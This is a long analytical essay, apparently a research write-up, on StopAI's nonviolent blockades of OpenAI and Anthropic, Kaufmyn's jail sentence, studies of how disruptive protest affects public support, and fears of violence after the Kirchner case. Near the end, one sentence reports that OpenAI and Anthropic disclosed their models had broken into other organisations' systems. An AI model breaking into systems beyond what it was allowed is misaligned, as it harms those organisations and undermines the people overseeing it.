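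The democratic objection is therefore strong when protesters blockade OpenAI to force it to stop, and fairly weak when they do so to ask the public to decide. Kaufmyn's sit-in was close enough to an appeal to the public to be defensible, though the chain was a mistake and StopAI's talk of shutting the company down weakened her case. If StopAI ever had enough people to keep OpenAI closed, its blockades would be much harder to justify, because a few thousand protesters would be deciding the matter for everyone else.

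## Whether disruptive protest wins or loses support

If the sit-in at OpenAI was an appeal to the public, the public's response matters. No published study appears to have tested how people react to a blockade of an AI company. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists Reichstadter's hunger strike among challenges to AI and their outcomes, but such a list can't show whether a protest changed anyone's mind. The useful evidence comes from other movements, especially the climate movement, whose frequent road blockades have given researchers many cases to study.

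Most of these studies agree that people dislike disruptive protesters. They agree much less about whether the dislike spreads to the cause.

### What people think of the protesters

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, which it defines as actions that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The movements included animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion campaigns, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme actions. In five of the six they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their politics. The last three experiments suggest that this happened because people thought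 the extreme actions immoral and felt less emotional connection to the movement, and so identified with it less.

Activists seem to expect extreme tactics to win people over. An earlier version of the paper, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, reports that self-described activists were willing to use such tactics for that reason. Roger Hallam's theory of protest, which a reader put to StopAI in 2024, at least avoids this mistake, because it doesn't require the protesters to be popular.

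Blocking a highway is much harsher than sitting outside a closed office. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tested a contrast closer to the choice the police gave Kaufmyn. In June 2023 they had 1,698 people in Germany each read one of three versions of an invented news story about a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. In the first version, the activists stood in a park next to the ministry. In the second they blocked the adjacent street, and in the third they blocked the street and an angry driver tried to pull one of them away.

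On a scale from 1 to 11, readers' support for the protest averaged 8.0 when it was held in a park and 5.9 when it blocked a street. Adding an angry driver made no significant difference. But all three groups of readers supported the protesters' demands about equally and had similar views of Fridays for Future, a milder climate group.

The participants were volunteers recruited online. They leaned left and two-thirds were men, but the results were similar in groups the sample underrepresented. Many also had fixed ideas about climate activists. Of those who read about the park, 23% later recalled that the activists had blocked a street. People who know nothing about StopAI might react more strongly to what they read. But StopAI's chain held up few people, if any, so readers would have less reason to be annoyed.

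Many Americans who would accept Kaufmyn's sit-in might object to Reichstadter chaining the door a few minutes earlier. In YouGov's *Protests* (2026), a survey of 1,140 American adults in April and May, 67% called a sit-in usually or always acceptable. Only 18% said the same of protesters locking themselves to structures, and 12% said so of blocking traffic. The survey didn't cover chaining someone else's door, or protests about AI.

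People's own accounts of how a protest affected them may be unreliable. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive tactics made them less supportive of efforts to address climate change, and 13% said more supportive. But in an experiment, reminding some participants of such protests didn't change their beliefs about climate change. Some of the 46% were probably expressing irritation rather than reporting a loss of support.

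### Whether moderate groups benefit

A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term after studying donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), an online magazine about protest. He concluded that radical Black groups, among which he counted Martin Luther King's organisation, had brought the moderate ones more money from white donors.

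Donations can't settle the question, because radicals sometimes turn to drastic tactics when moderates are already getting the attention. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg therefore ran two experiments with 2,772 people in all for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Each participant read about an activist group whose tactics and aims the researchers varied, then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone.

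In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical version of the first group blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks. Some of its activists advocated violence. These tactics cut average support for the group from 3.94 to 2.99, but raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, on climate, activists damaged property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderates, measured on a different scale, rose from 69.3 to 73.2. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, and people identified with them more. Neither experiment found a loss of support for the wider cause.

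Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive of the moderates than a randomly chosen participant from the other half of the experiment about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

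A radical aim reduced support for the first group even more than radical tactics did. Its support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals for food instead of improving farms, and this did little to raise support for the moderates. StopAI might lose support in the same way, since its demand for a permanent global ban is about as radical as a demand can be. But Americans may not find it so radical, since most of those polled in 2023 said regulators should prevent superintelligence.

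Simpson and colleagues admit that their design may favour the moderates, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast. Outside an experiment, people may hear about the two groups weeks apart, or never hear of the moderates at all.

The best-known evidence from a real protest comes from November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week by climbing onto its overhead gantries. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people shortly before the protests and again afterwards. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) reported in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Social Change Lab, the research group that commissioned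 the polling, says support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

The protests probably caused only part of that rise. The United Nations climate summit COP27 took place at the same time, and with 92% of respondents aware of Just Stop Oil by the end, the study had no real control group. The researchers reply that awareness of Just Stop Oil went with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which suggests that general climate news wasn't responsible. That is reasonable, but the effect it leaves is tiny. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth:

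0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02

Average support rose by 0.06 points, so on these figures greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about a third of the increase.

Other studies of the radical flank effect have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people in Britain and the United States read invented newspaper articles about protests. In the British experiment, with 485 people, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the American experiment, with 455, its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found that radicals can help or hurt moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence.

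A positive effect also depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth is well known in Britain, and few people would confuse it with Just Stop Oil. PauseAI, StopAI and Stop the AI Race are small and new, and their names are easy to confuse for anyone who only sees a headline. Legislators can learn the difference, but most voters have no reason to, so PauseAI may get some of the blame for another group's blockade and little of the benefit.

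### Attention, and what it is attention to

Disruptive protest attracts a lot of news coverage. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, counted articles in British newspapers over three years and found that Just Stop Oil received considerably more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march at least a hundred times larger than Just Stop Oil's biggest protest, but received less coverage that month than Just Stop Oil did for its disruptive protests.

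The coverage was mostly about the disruption. The news database Factiva most often categorised the articles as civil unrest or crime. Only about 14% mentioned oil and gas licences, although Just Stop Oil's main demand was that the government stop issuing new ones. Reporters also quoted the activists less over time. When the researchers surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy what it wanted. In a separate survey, 16% viewed it favourably.

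The public was still as worried about climate change as before. Newspapers wrote more about oil and gas licences when Just Stop Oil was in the news, and the two main parties took opposite sides on the issue. The Conservative government used the group to argue for new licences, calling Labour the political wing of Just Stop Oil. Opinion turned against a ban on new licences for a while in 2023 and later turned back. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift more to the government than to the protesters, but the group's unpopularity gave the government a way to argue against a ban.

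*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a post by boiledfrogs and Vandeweerdt, reports preliminary results from a newer experiment using real news stories. The experiment compared 2,573 British adults who had each just read one of 100 articles about disruptive environmental protests with 649 who had read none. Readers were 13 percentage points more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems (from a baseline of 13%). Their support for three environmental policies was 3 points higher (from 47%), but they were 5 points less likely to see themselves as environmentalists (from 54%). The post gives these differences in "%", but the sample sizes suggest it means percentage points. The reactions were measured minutes after reading one article and may fade.

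### How one protest can do all of this

Someone stuck behind a climate blockade might decide that the protesters are a menace, think about climate change for the first time in months, and conclude that Friends of the Earth seems sensible. Because one person can have all three reactions, researchers who measure different ones will report different results.

| Study | What it compared | The protesters | Moderate groups | The cause |
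|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Extreme and milder protests | Less support | Not compared | Less support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Radical and moderate tactics | Less support | Slightly more support | No change |
| Joly and colleagues | A blocked street and a protest in a park | Less support for the protest | No change | No change |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Opinion before and after the M25 protests | Not the focus | Slightly more support | No clear link |
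| boiledfrogs and Vandeweerdt | Reading a news story and reading none | Fewer readers identified as environmentalists | Not compared | More attention, slightly more support |

James Ozden, who co-wrote the M25 study, objects in his critique *Feinberg et al., 2020* that such experiments make everyone read about a protest, whether it is moderate or extreme, whereas in real life far more people hear about the extreme one. For example, if a march reached 10,000 people and made 5% of them care more about AI, it would gain 500 people. If a blockade reached a million and made only 1% care more, it would gain 10,000, even if it also left 300,000 people disliking StopAI.

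Ozden is right that the experiments leave this out. But if the average reader ends up slightly less favourable to the cause, as in five of the six experiments he criticises, more publicity does the movement more harm.

The studies seem to disagree about that effect. One explanation is that the experiments used different protests and causes. Another is that most people made up their minds about climate change long ago, so one more story about a blocked road hardly changes their views. Their views on AI may be less settled. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, begin by observing that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue. A blockade of an AI company might therefore change more minds than a blockade over oil, but the climate studies cannot show whether it would win or lose support.

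### The evidence that nonviolence works

StopAI's members like to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2011 book by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They explain this partly by arguing that nonviolent campaigns seem more legitimate and attract more people. StopAI's hope of rallying 3.5% of the population also comes from Chenoweth, who observed that governments almost never survived once that share had actively joined a campaign against them.

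This is a good reason for StopAI to stay nonviolent, but it is little help in judging blockades. Chenoweth and Stephan studied attempts to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win territory. Someone who wants a new law for one industry doesn't need soldiers to desert or a president to flee, and may face opponents who care about the issue far more than the public does. A campaign can also choose nonviolence because its chances are already good, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is.

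The comparison was also between violent and nonviolent campaigns, and StopAI and PauseAI are both nonviolent, so it doesn't show whether Kaufmyn would do better to sit in the doorway or stand on the sidewalk. If nonviolent campaigns succeed because many people take part, the better tactic is the one more people will join, and far more people will attend a march than risk a criminal record.

### What the public heard about Kaufmyn

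StopAI attracted little attention by its own efforts, as the turnout at its press conferences showed. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came when the trial began, and it described the group's online presence as meagre and its organisers as hard to reach. Kaufmyn thought "a lot of people" were probably watching the livestream, and said the court's short notice had left little time for publicity. But the crowd was no bigger after the sentence, when Gazetteer SF noted that the group was still struggling to gain traction in San Francisco even as public anger about AI grew.

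It was Kaufmyn's jailing that drew international coverage, from outlets in at least five countries, including Israel, India and Jordan. Trials and sentences also brought Just Stop Oil much coverage in Britain, although its members were already famous by then.

Most headlines focused on the novelty. The Israeli site ynet ran a headline saying that a 69-year-old woman, "the first in the world", had protested against AI and gone to jail. The article itself was more informative, explaining that StopAI wants to halt the race to superhuman AI because nobody knows how to guarantee that people will stay in control of it.

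*First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) is a short item in the business section of Al Bawaba, a Jordanian outlet. It embeds an X post that quotes Kaufmyn calling it "frightening and appalling" that the companies' chiefs "know the dangers" and carry on. The item doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, so a reader would have to guess what the dangers were. The Israeli article includes the same post and also relied on American and British reports, so the story seems to have spread by outlets picking it up from one another.

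The coverage therefore conveyed that a woman of 69 cared enough about AI to go to jail, and often that she thought the executives reckless. It included less about why a machine smarter than people might kill them, and even less about a global ban. Democracy Now! was an exception because it broadcast her words from jail. Just Stop Oil, a famous group, got its demand across to no more than 17 people in 250, so a week of stories about StopAI, an unknown one, probably taught very few readers what it wants.

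In one respect, though, Kaufmyn had better publicity than most disruptive protesters. The blockade was a year and a half old and there were no angry commuters to interview, so reporters wrote about her age and her sentence. Many people dislike jailing peaceful protesters. In a 2023 British survey commissioned by Berglund and colleagues, only 29% chose prison as the most appropriate punishment for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road, while 39% wanted a minor punishment or none. But in a survey the next year about Just Stop Oil's activists in particular, a majority welcomed their harsh sentences. Kaufmyn may have benefited because few people had come to dislike StopAI.

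### Other reasons for concern in August 2026

No one appears to have polled the public about Kaufmyn or published figures on searches for her name or new recruits to StopAI. Climate protest shows what a large effect might look like. According to the Big Issue, a British magazine, Google searches for terms such as "climate emergency" rose by 2,000% in 2019, with spikes around major acts of civil disobedience in which thousands of people took part. The clearest surge in sign-ups to a group campaigning on AI was at PauseAI, and it came with Jacob Coxon's warning in September rather than with the jailing.

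Americans were already uneasy about AI before most of them could have heard of Kaufmyn. In an April survey by YouGov (2026), 75% wanted more regulation of AI. The following month the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (2026), attributed public anger about AI to energy prices, fear of losing jobs, and worries about children's education and mental health, but did not list extinction among the causes.

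The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults conducted between 16 June and 19 July, in the weeks just after the verdict. In the survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same as in the spring. The share expecting AI to harm the country was 39%, statistically unchanged from 42%, but opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. If the verdict had any effect on national opinion about AI, it was too small for this survey to detect.

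The campaigns against data centres have also won more than StopAI has. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes how public pressure led the aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, to remove data centres from the town's permitted land uses in October 2024, which ended a planned project. The residents wanted something their own representatives could grant in one vote.

Between the Annenberg survey and Kaufmyn's surrender, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and more than a thousand AI company employees signed their letter. Any of these events could have alarmed people more than a short jail sentence did, so a later poll showing a rise in concern couldn't by itself show how much of the rise was due to Kaufmyn.

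An experiment could test whether the sit-in at OpenAI's door won or lost support. Researchers could give one group a news report of the sit-in and another group a version in which the protesters stayed on the sidewalk, then ask both whether they support StopAI, PauseAI and a ban on superintelligence. A third group could read about the jailing. The researchers would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

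## Whether blockades and jail terms lead to restraint, imitation or violence

Prosecutors hope jail will deter other activists and people who might become activists, while StopAI hopes the example of its blockades will bring them in. Some critics fear that people who break the law because they expect human extinction will go on to hurt somebody. By early December 2026 there was some evidence on each of these possibilities, most of it from San Francisco.

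### Outside Anthropic on 19 November

Kaufmyn said after she was sentenced that she was undeterred and would keep organising even in jail, Gazetteer SF reported. Three months after her release, StopAI blocked another door, at Anthropic. The company's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering ever. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that more than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters on Howard Street. Some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.

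Around noon, dozens of protesters sat or stood in the doorway of Anthropic's headquarters, and private security guards couldn't persuade them to leave. "Dozens" comes from Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026), which otherwise seems to rely heavily on KQED. Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that at least four people were in handcuffs by 2:30 p.m. Officers then formed a wall in front of the door, while StopAI's remaining members paced around the building with signs. Katsuyama (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* that the police acted at the request of the building's owner and cited the four.

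One of the four was Guido Reichstadter, who had locked the chain at OpenAI. The names of the other three don't appear to be public, and no report says Kaufmyn was among them. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who had protested against nuclear weapons as a young woman, helped block the entrance and told reporters, "This is a crime scene." Jacob Coxon, David Krueger and Katja Grace also attended the rally, but no report says any of them blocked the door. Nine days before the rally, Grace had complained that people around her were too nervous about involving the public.

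A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. The police would not confirm the charges that day because they were still investigating, and by early December there was no public report that the District Attorney had filed any. Little can be concluded from this so soon after the arrests, since Kaufmyn waited about sixteen months for her sentence.

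The Anthropic blockade was more disruptive than the one at OpenAI in that it took place during working hours on a weekday. But it was also milder, since the reports describe people in a doorway and don't mention a chain. Nobody in StopAI has said that the group gave up the chain because of Kaufmyn's conviction, but if it did, the prosecution made its protests safer without ending them.

Court orders probably had little to do with the choice of company, because a record-breaking share sale would have drawn protesters to Howard Street anyway. They might have played some part, since Kaufmyn's stay-away order covers OpenAI's headquarters and a judge had earlier barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises, but neither order is known to cover Anthropic. StopAI had evidently not given up protesting against the companies when it turned to City Hall.

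### Whom jail deters

Reichstadter is the clearest example of someone undeterred by arrest and short jail terms. In 2022, Morgan reports, he spent two weeks on hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of Miami-Dade County's mayor, and 28 hours on top of the bridge in Washington. He was already facing charges for earlier blockades when he went to OpenAI's door with a chain. He returned there in December 2025, apparently defying the judge's order, and went to jail. Eleven months later, police arrested him at Anthropic.

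Kaufmyn told reporters before her trial that she wasn't afraid of jail if going there helped humanity. For StopAI, jail can be part of the plan. Its founders consulted *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 handbook by the American political scientist Gene Sharp, which includes "seeking imprisonment" among its tactics. The threat of jail is a much weaker deterrent to someone who has chosen jail as a way to be heard.

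Criminologists have found that punishment deters mainly through the likelihood of getting caught. The American criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, that the evidence for this is much more consistent than the evidence that harsher sentences deter. His conclusion fits burglars better than it fits StopAI. A burglar who expects to be caught stays at home, but StopAI's members have already accepted that they will be caught, and they call the press and wait for the police to arrive.

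Research on protesters is more mixed. *Repression, Micromobilization, and Political Protest*, a 1990 study of opponents of nuclear power in West Germany by the sociologists Karl-Dieter Opp and Wolfgang Roehl, found that punishment can directly discourage protest, but can also increase it when people think the punishment illegitimate and belong to groups that encourage protest. Kaufmyn meets both conditions, but a software engineer attending her first march may meet neither and might be deterred by reading about a 14-day sentence.

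People like that engineer are hard to count because those who stay home rarely give interviews. The Anthropic blockade offers limited evidence. If dozens of people were in the doorway at noon and the police arrested only four at 2:30, most of the blockaders avoided arrest. Some may have feared a criminal record, while others may have agreed in advance to leave when the police arrived or left for unrelated reasons. No published account establishes their reasons.

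Mass arrests have sometimes worn a movement down. In Albany, Georgia, in 1961 and 1962, police chief Laurie Pritchett had his officers arrest civil rights protesters without beating them in public, and sent the overflow to jails in neighbouring counties. The campaign ran short of people willing to go to jail while Pritchett still had cells available, and Martin Luther King Jr. left the city without having won desegregation. StopAI is far smaller and would run out of volunteers much sooner if it tried to fill the jail.

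Much longer sentences than Kaufmyn's may also deter protesters. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, after British judges had sentenced some of its members to years in prison. But the group said it was stopping because the government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences, so it is hard to tell how much the sentences influenced the decision.

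A week in jail therefore seems unlikely to stop StopAI's most committed members, though it may help keep the group small. That would still be a serious setback, because StopAI needs far more people to force a company to close. Jenkins could realistically expect little more than that from one misdemeanour case.

### Whether others are following her

StopAI wanted others to copy its blockades. In its 2024 press release, reproduced in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, it called them "a way to signal to the concerned public that they can act". By late 2026 more people were taking direct action against AI companies, but there was little sign that they had got the idea from Kaufmyn.

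On Monday 10 August, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington office and unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future", Wilkins reports. Two hours later, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Kaufmyn surrendered that Friday, so her time in jail can't have inspired them. Her conviction in June could have, but most international coverage of her case came in August, and no participant appears to have cited her.

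The students also had different reasons for being there. Raya Gupta, one of the student organisers, spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that "keep getting bought by Big Tech". QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, organised the sit-in. Sunrise had held a well-known sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's congressional office in 2018, so it had little need of Kaufmyn's example. The students' sit-in was one of many protests planned in more than 20 states that month.

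Britain's Pull the Plug is a more likely imitator, because its members burst into a technology industry dinner in the autumn, after Kaufmyn's jailing made the news in Britain. But Pull the Plug and StopAI both have ties to Extinction Rebellion, so they may resemble each other because both learned from the climate movement. Nobody from Pull the Plug seems to have publicly credited Kaufmyn either.

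On the day of the Anthropic blockade, police also arrested several people outside the Nasdaq building in New York, organisers told the progressive news site Common Dreams (*‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*). One of those arrested wanted to "freeze reckless AI development", which StopAI would welcome, but also opposed a bailout for technology companies if the AI boom collapsed. Stop Funding Billionaires, a campaign that helped organise the protest, was worried that workers' pension funds would be left with the losses. The share sale is enough to explain why both protests happened that day.

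The one documented case of a StopAI founder's example spreading involved a lawful protest. A few days after Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, Michaël Trazzi started one outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Morgan writes that Reichstadter had inspired him. Trazzi did not adopt the blockades, and he later helped to organise the large lawful marches in San Francisco.

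Elliot Callender may have been following the same example when he began a fast outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the blockade. He chose the same company and tactic as Reichstadter. He told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days, and that he planned to protest at OpenAI next. By the third day a second protester had joined him. Like Kaufmyn, he turned to politicians, urging Californians to ask Governor Newsom for a legislative session on recursive self-improvement.

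A hunger strike is in some ways easier to copy than a blockade, because one person can start it without a lawyer or a crowd and without getting a criminal record. It is much more physically dangerous, but the risk falls on the protester, and it doesn't stop anyone else from entering the building.

Kaufmyn may still have influenced people who haven't mentioned her. If Focal News is right that dozens of people were in Anthropic's doorway, that was more than StopAI had attracted to her press conferences. But Coxon's resignation, the companies' hacking disclosures and the share sale had all happened since her sentence, and any of them would be a more obvious reason to turn up.

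### Sam Kirchner's break with StopAI

The fear that this kind of activism leads to violence stems largely from the case of Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of StopAI who spoke through the bullhorn at OpenAI's door. He had often publicly committed to nonviolence, and his friends say they believed him. They also describe him as hot-headed and say he was distressed by his belief that smarter-than-human AI was imminent and would almost certainly kill everyone. He often talked about how it might kill his sister. Sorgen, who had once become deeply depressed when people ignored her warnings about nuclear weapons, sometimes told him to tone it down and take a breath.

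Kirchner broke with the other organisers on Sunday 16 November 2025, a few days before he was due in court. At a meeting to plan a demonstration, they quarrelled over the wording of its message. Matthew Hall, whom the group had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, wanted a more hopeful tone than the grim warnings Kirchner preferred. Kirchner walked out, saying he would carry out his idea alone.

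That evening, according to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to StopAI's money. Hall says he refused because he was worried about what Kirchner might spend it on, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. Kirchner does not appear to have given his side.

According to Hall, Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but exasperated by the movement's slow progress, and told Hall that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members of StopAI called the San Francisco police to say they were concerned about what Kirchner might do, but nothing came of the call. The group expelled him and dealt with the matter privately for the next few days.

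When Kirchner failed to appear in court, StopAI members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. They called the police again and warned several AI companies that he was missing and might be dangerous. Goldman reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on Friday 21 November, telling employees that Kirchner had reportedly "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to them. Before dawn that day, he had announced online that he was no longer part of StopAI.

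The next day, StopAI said in a post quoted by KQED that the alleged assault and Kirchner's statements had made its members fear he "might procure a weapon" to use against AI company employees. The group added that its members still cared about him.

Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind but taken his bicycle, and Kaufmyn and Sorgen guessed that he had gone camping. Nobody in StopAI had seen him again by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. Asked about him at her press conference, she turned to the livestream camera and said, "Sam, if you're watching this, please reach out to us," according to Gazetteer SF. There is no public report that anyone has found him, or that he has attacked anybody at an AI company.

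His story supports some of the critics' fears. His friends say he thought everyone he loved would soon be dead, and that he lost patience with nonviolence because it was too slow. StopAI's short deadlines can only have made him more impatient. But the blockades he took part in were peaceful, and he broke with the group nine months after the February 2025 blockade, so there is little reason to call them a first step towards violence. The alleged assault was on a fellow activist in a dispute over money, and the threat to OpenAI's staff, though alarming, led to no known attack.

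StopAI mostly acted well. Its members called the police within a day of the alleged assault and later warned AI companies, which they wanted the government to shut down. They could have done so a few days sooner. A StopAI adviser wrote afterwards that he felt responsible for failing to see how far Kirchner might go. Hall said the group would put more emphasis on the possibility of a better future instead of "just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary".

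### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Reporters immediately looked at the groups that had been warning about extinction. StopAI and PauseAI both said the suspect had never been a member.

If that is right, we can't tell from the attack whether sitting in doorways makes people violent. The movement's rhetoric could still have influenced the suspect, because anyone can read a warning about extinction without joining the group that published it. It is also hard to establish the cause of a single attack. The suspect's beliefs may have mattered a great deal, but so may other things in his life, and a criminal trial is better suited to establishing both than a dispute between campaigners and their critics.

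Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger from AI very seriously, wrote in *AI #164* that the attempt had failed but that "we might not be so lucky if there is a next time". He had called political violence "never acceptable" in the title of an earlier post about such attacks.

### Whether fear of extinction sets any limit

Believing that everyone might die within three years, Kaufmyn sat in front of a door. Critics worry that nothing in this belief limits people to peaceful protest. If everyone is about to die, almost anything that might prevent it can seem justified, including murder.

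Counting expected lives shows why they worry. By that measure alone, killing one person would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by two in 8 billion, because it would save two lives in expectation. Nobody could measure such a small change, so a frightened person could easily persuade himself that an attack would achieve it.

One reply is that violence would backfire. An attack could turn the public against everyone who warns about AI, give governments a reason to suppress lawful protest, and win sympathy for the companies. Yudkowsky adds that stopping one person or company would achieve almost nothing. These are good reasons to expect an attack to make things worse, and research on violent and nonviolent campaigns supports that expectation. But they depend on predictions, and someone desperate enough might decide that his attack would be the exception.

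Mowshowitz's "never" is safer because it leaves no room for calculating whether violence would save more lives than it takes. Most people believe that they may not kill an innocent person even to save several others, and a belief about AI doesn't have to change that. StopAI's founders put a similar limit on the right to obstruct that they claimed, which Reichstadter described at OpenAI's door as a right to take *nonviolent* action. The critics are correct that the fear of extinction doesn't itself rule out violence. That limit has to come from a person's other moral beliefs, as it does for people who fear nuclear war or believe that abortion is killing.

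Most people who share the fear seem to have such a limit. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July letter about pacing AI, and there has been no wave of sabotage. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study political radicalisation, treat radical opinions and radical actions separately because very few people who hold such opinions act on them. This is somewhat reassuring, but a single attacker can do terrible harm.

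It would also be odd to blame only activists for the frightening message. Anthropic, which builds the technology, warned in the paperwork for its share sale that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Pho notes. People could still read that warning if StopAI never mentioned extinction again. It is reasonable to ask campaigners to avoid claims they can't support, such as a 99% chance of extinction or a confident date for it, because an exaggerated deadline makes patient methods look useless. But it would be too much to ask them to keep quiet about a danger they have good reason to believe in.

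Valerie Sizemore of StopAI argues that nonviolent protest gives frightened people something to do other than violence. Kirchner's case complicates her argument, because he had that outlet and had helped create it, but it seems to have stopped working for him once he decided it was too slow. Still, his colleagues knew him well enough to notice the change and were willing to report him. If he had been alone with the same fears, the police and OpenAI might have had no warning.
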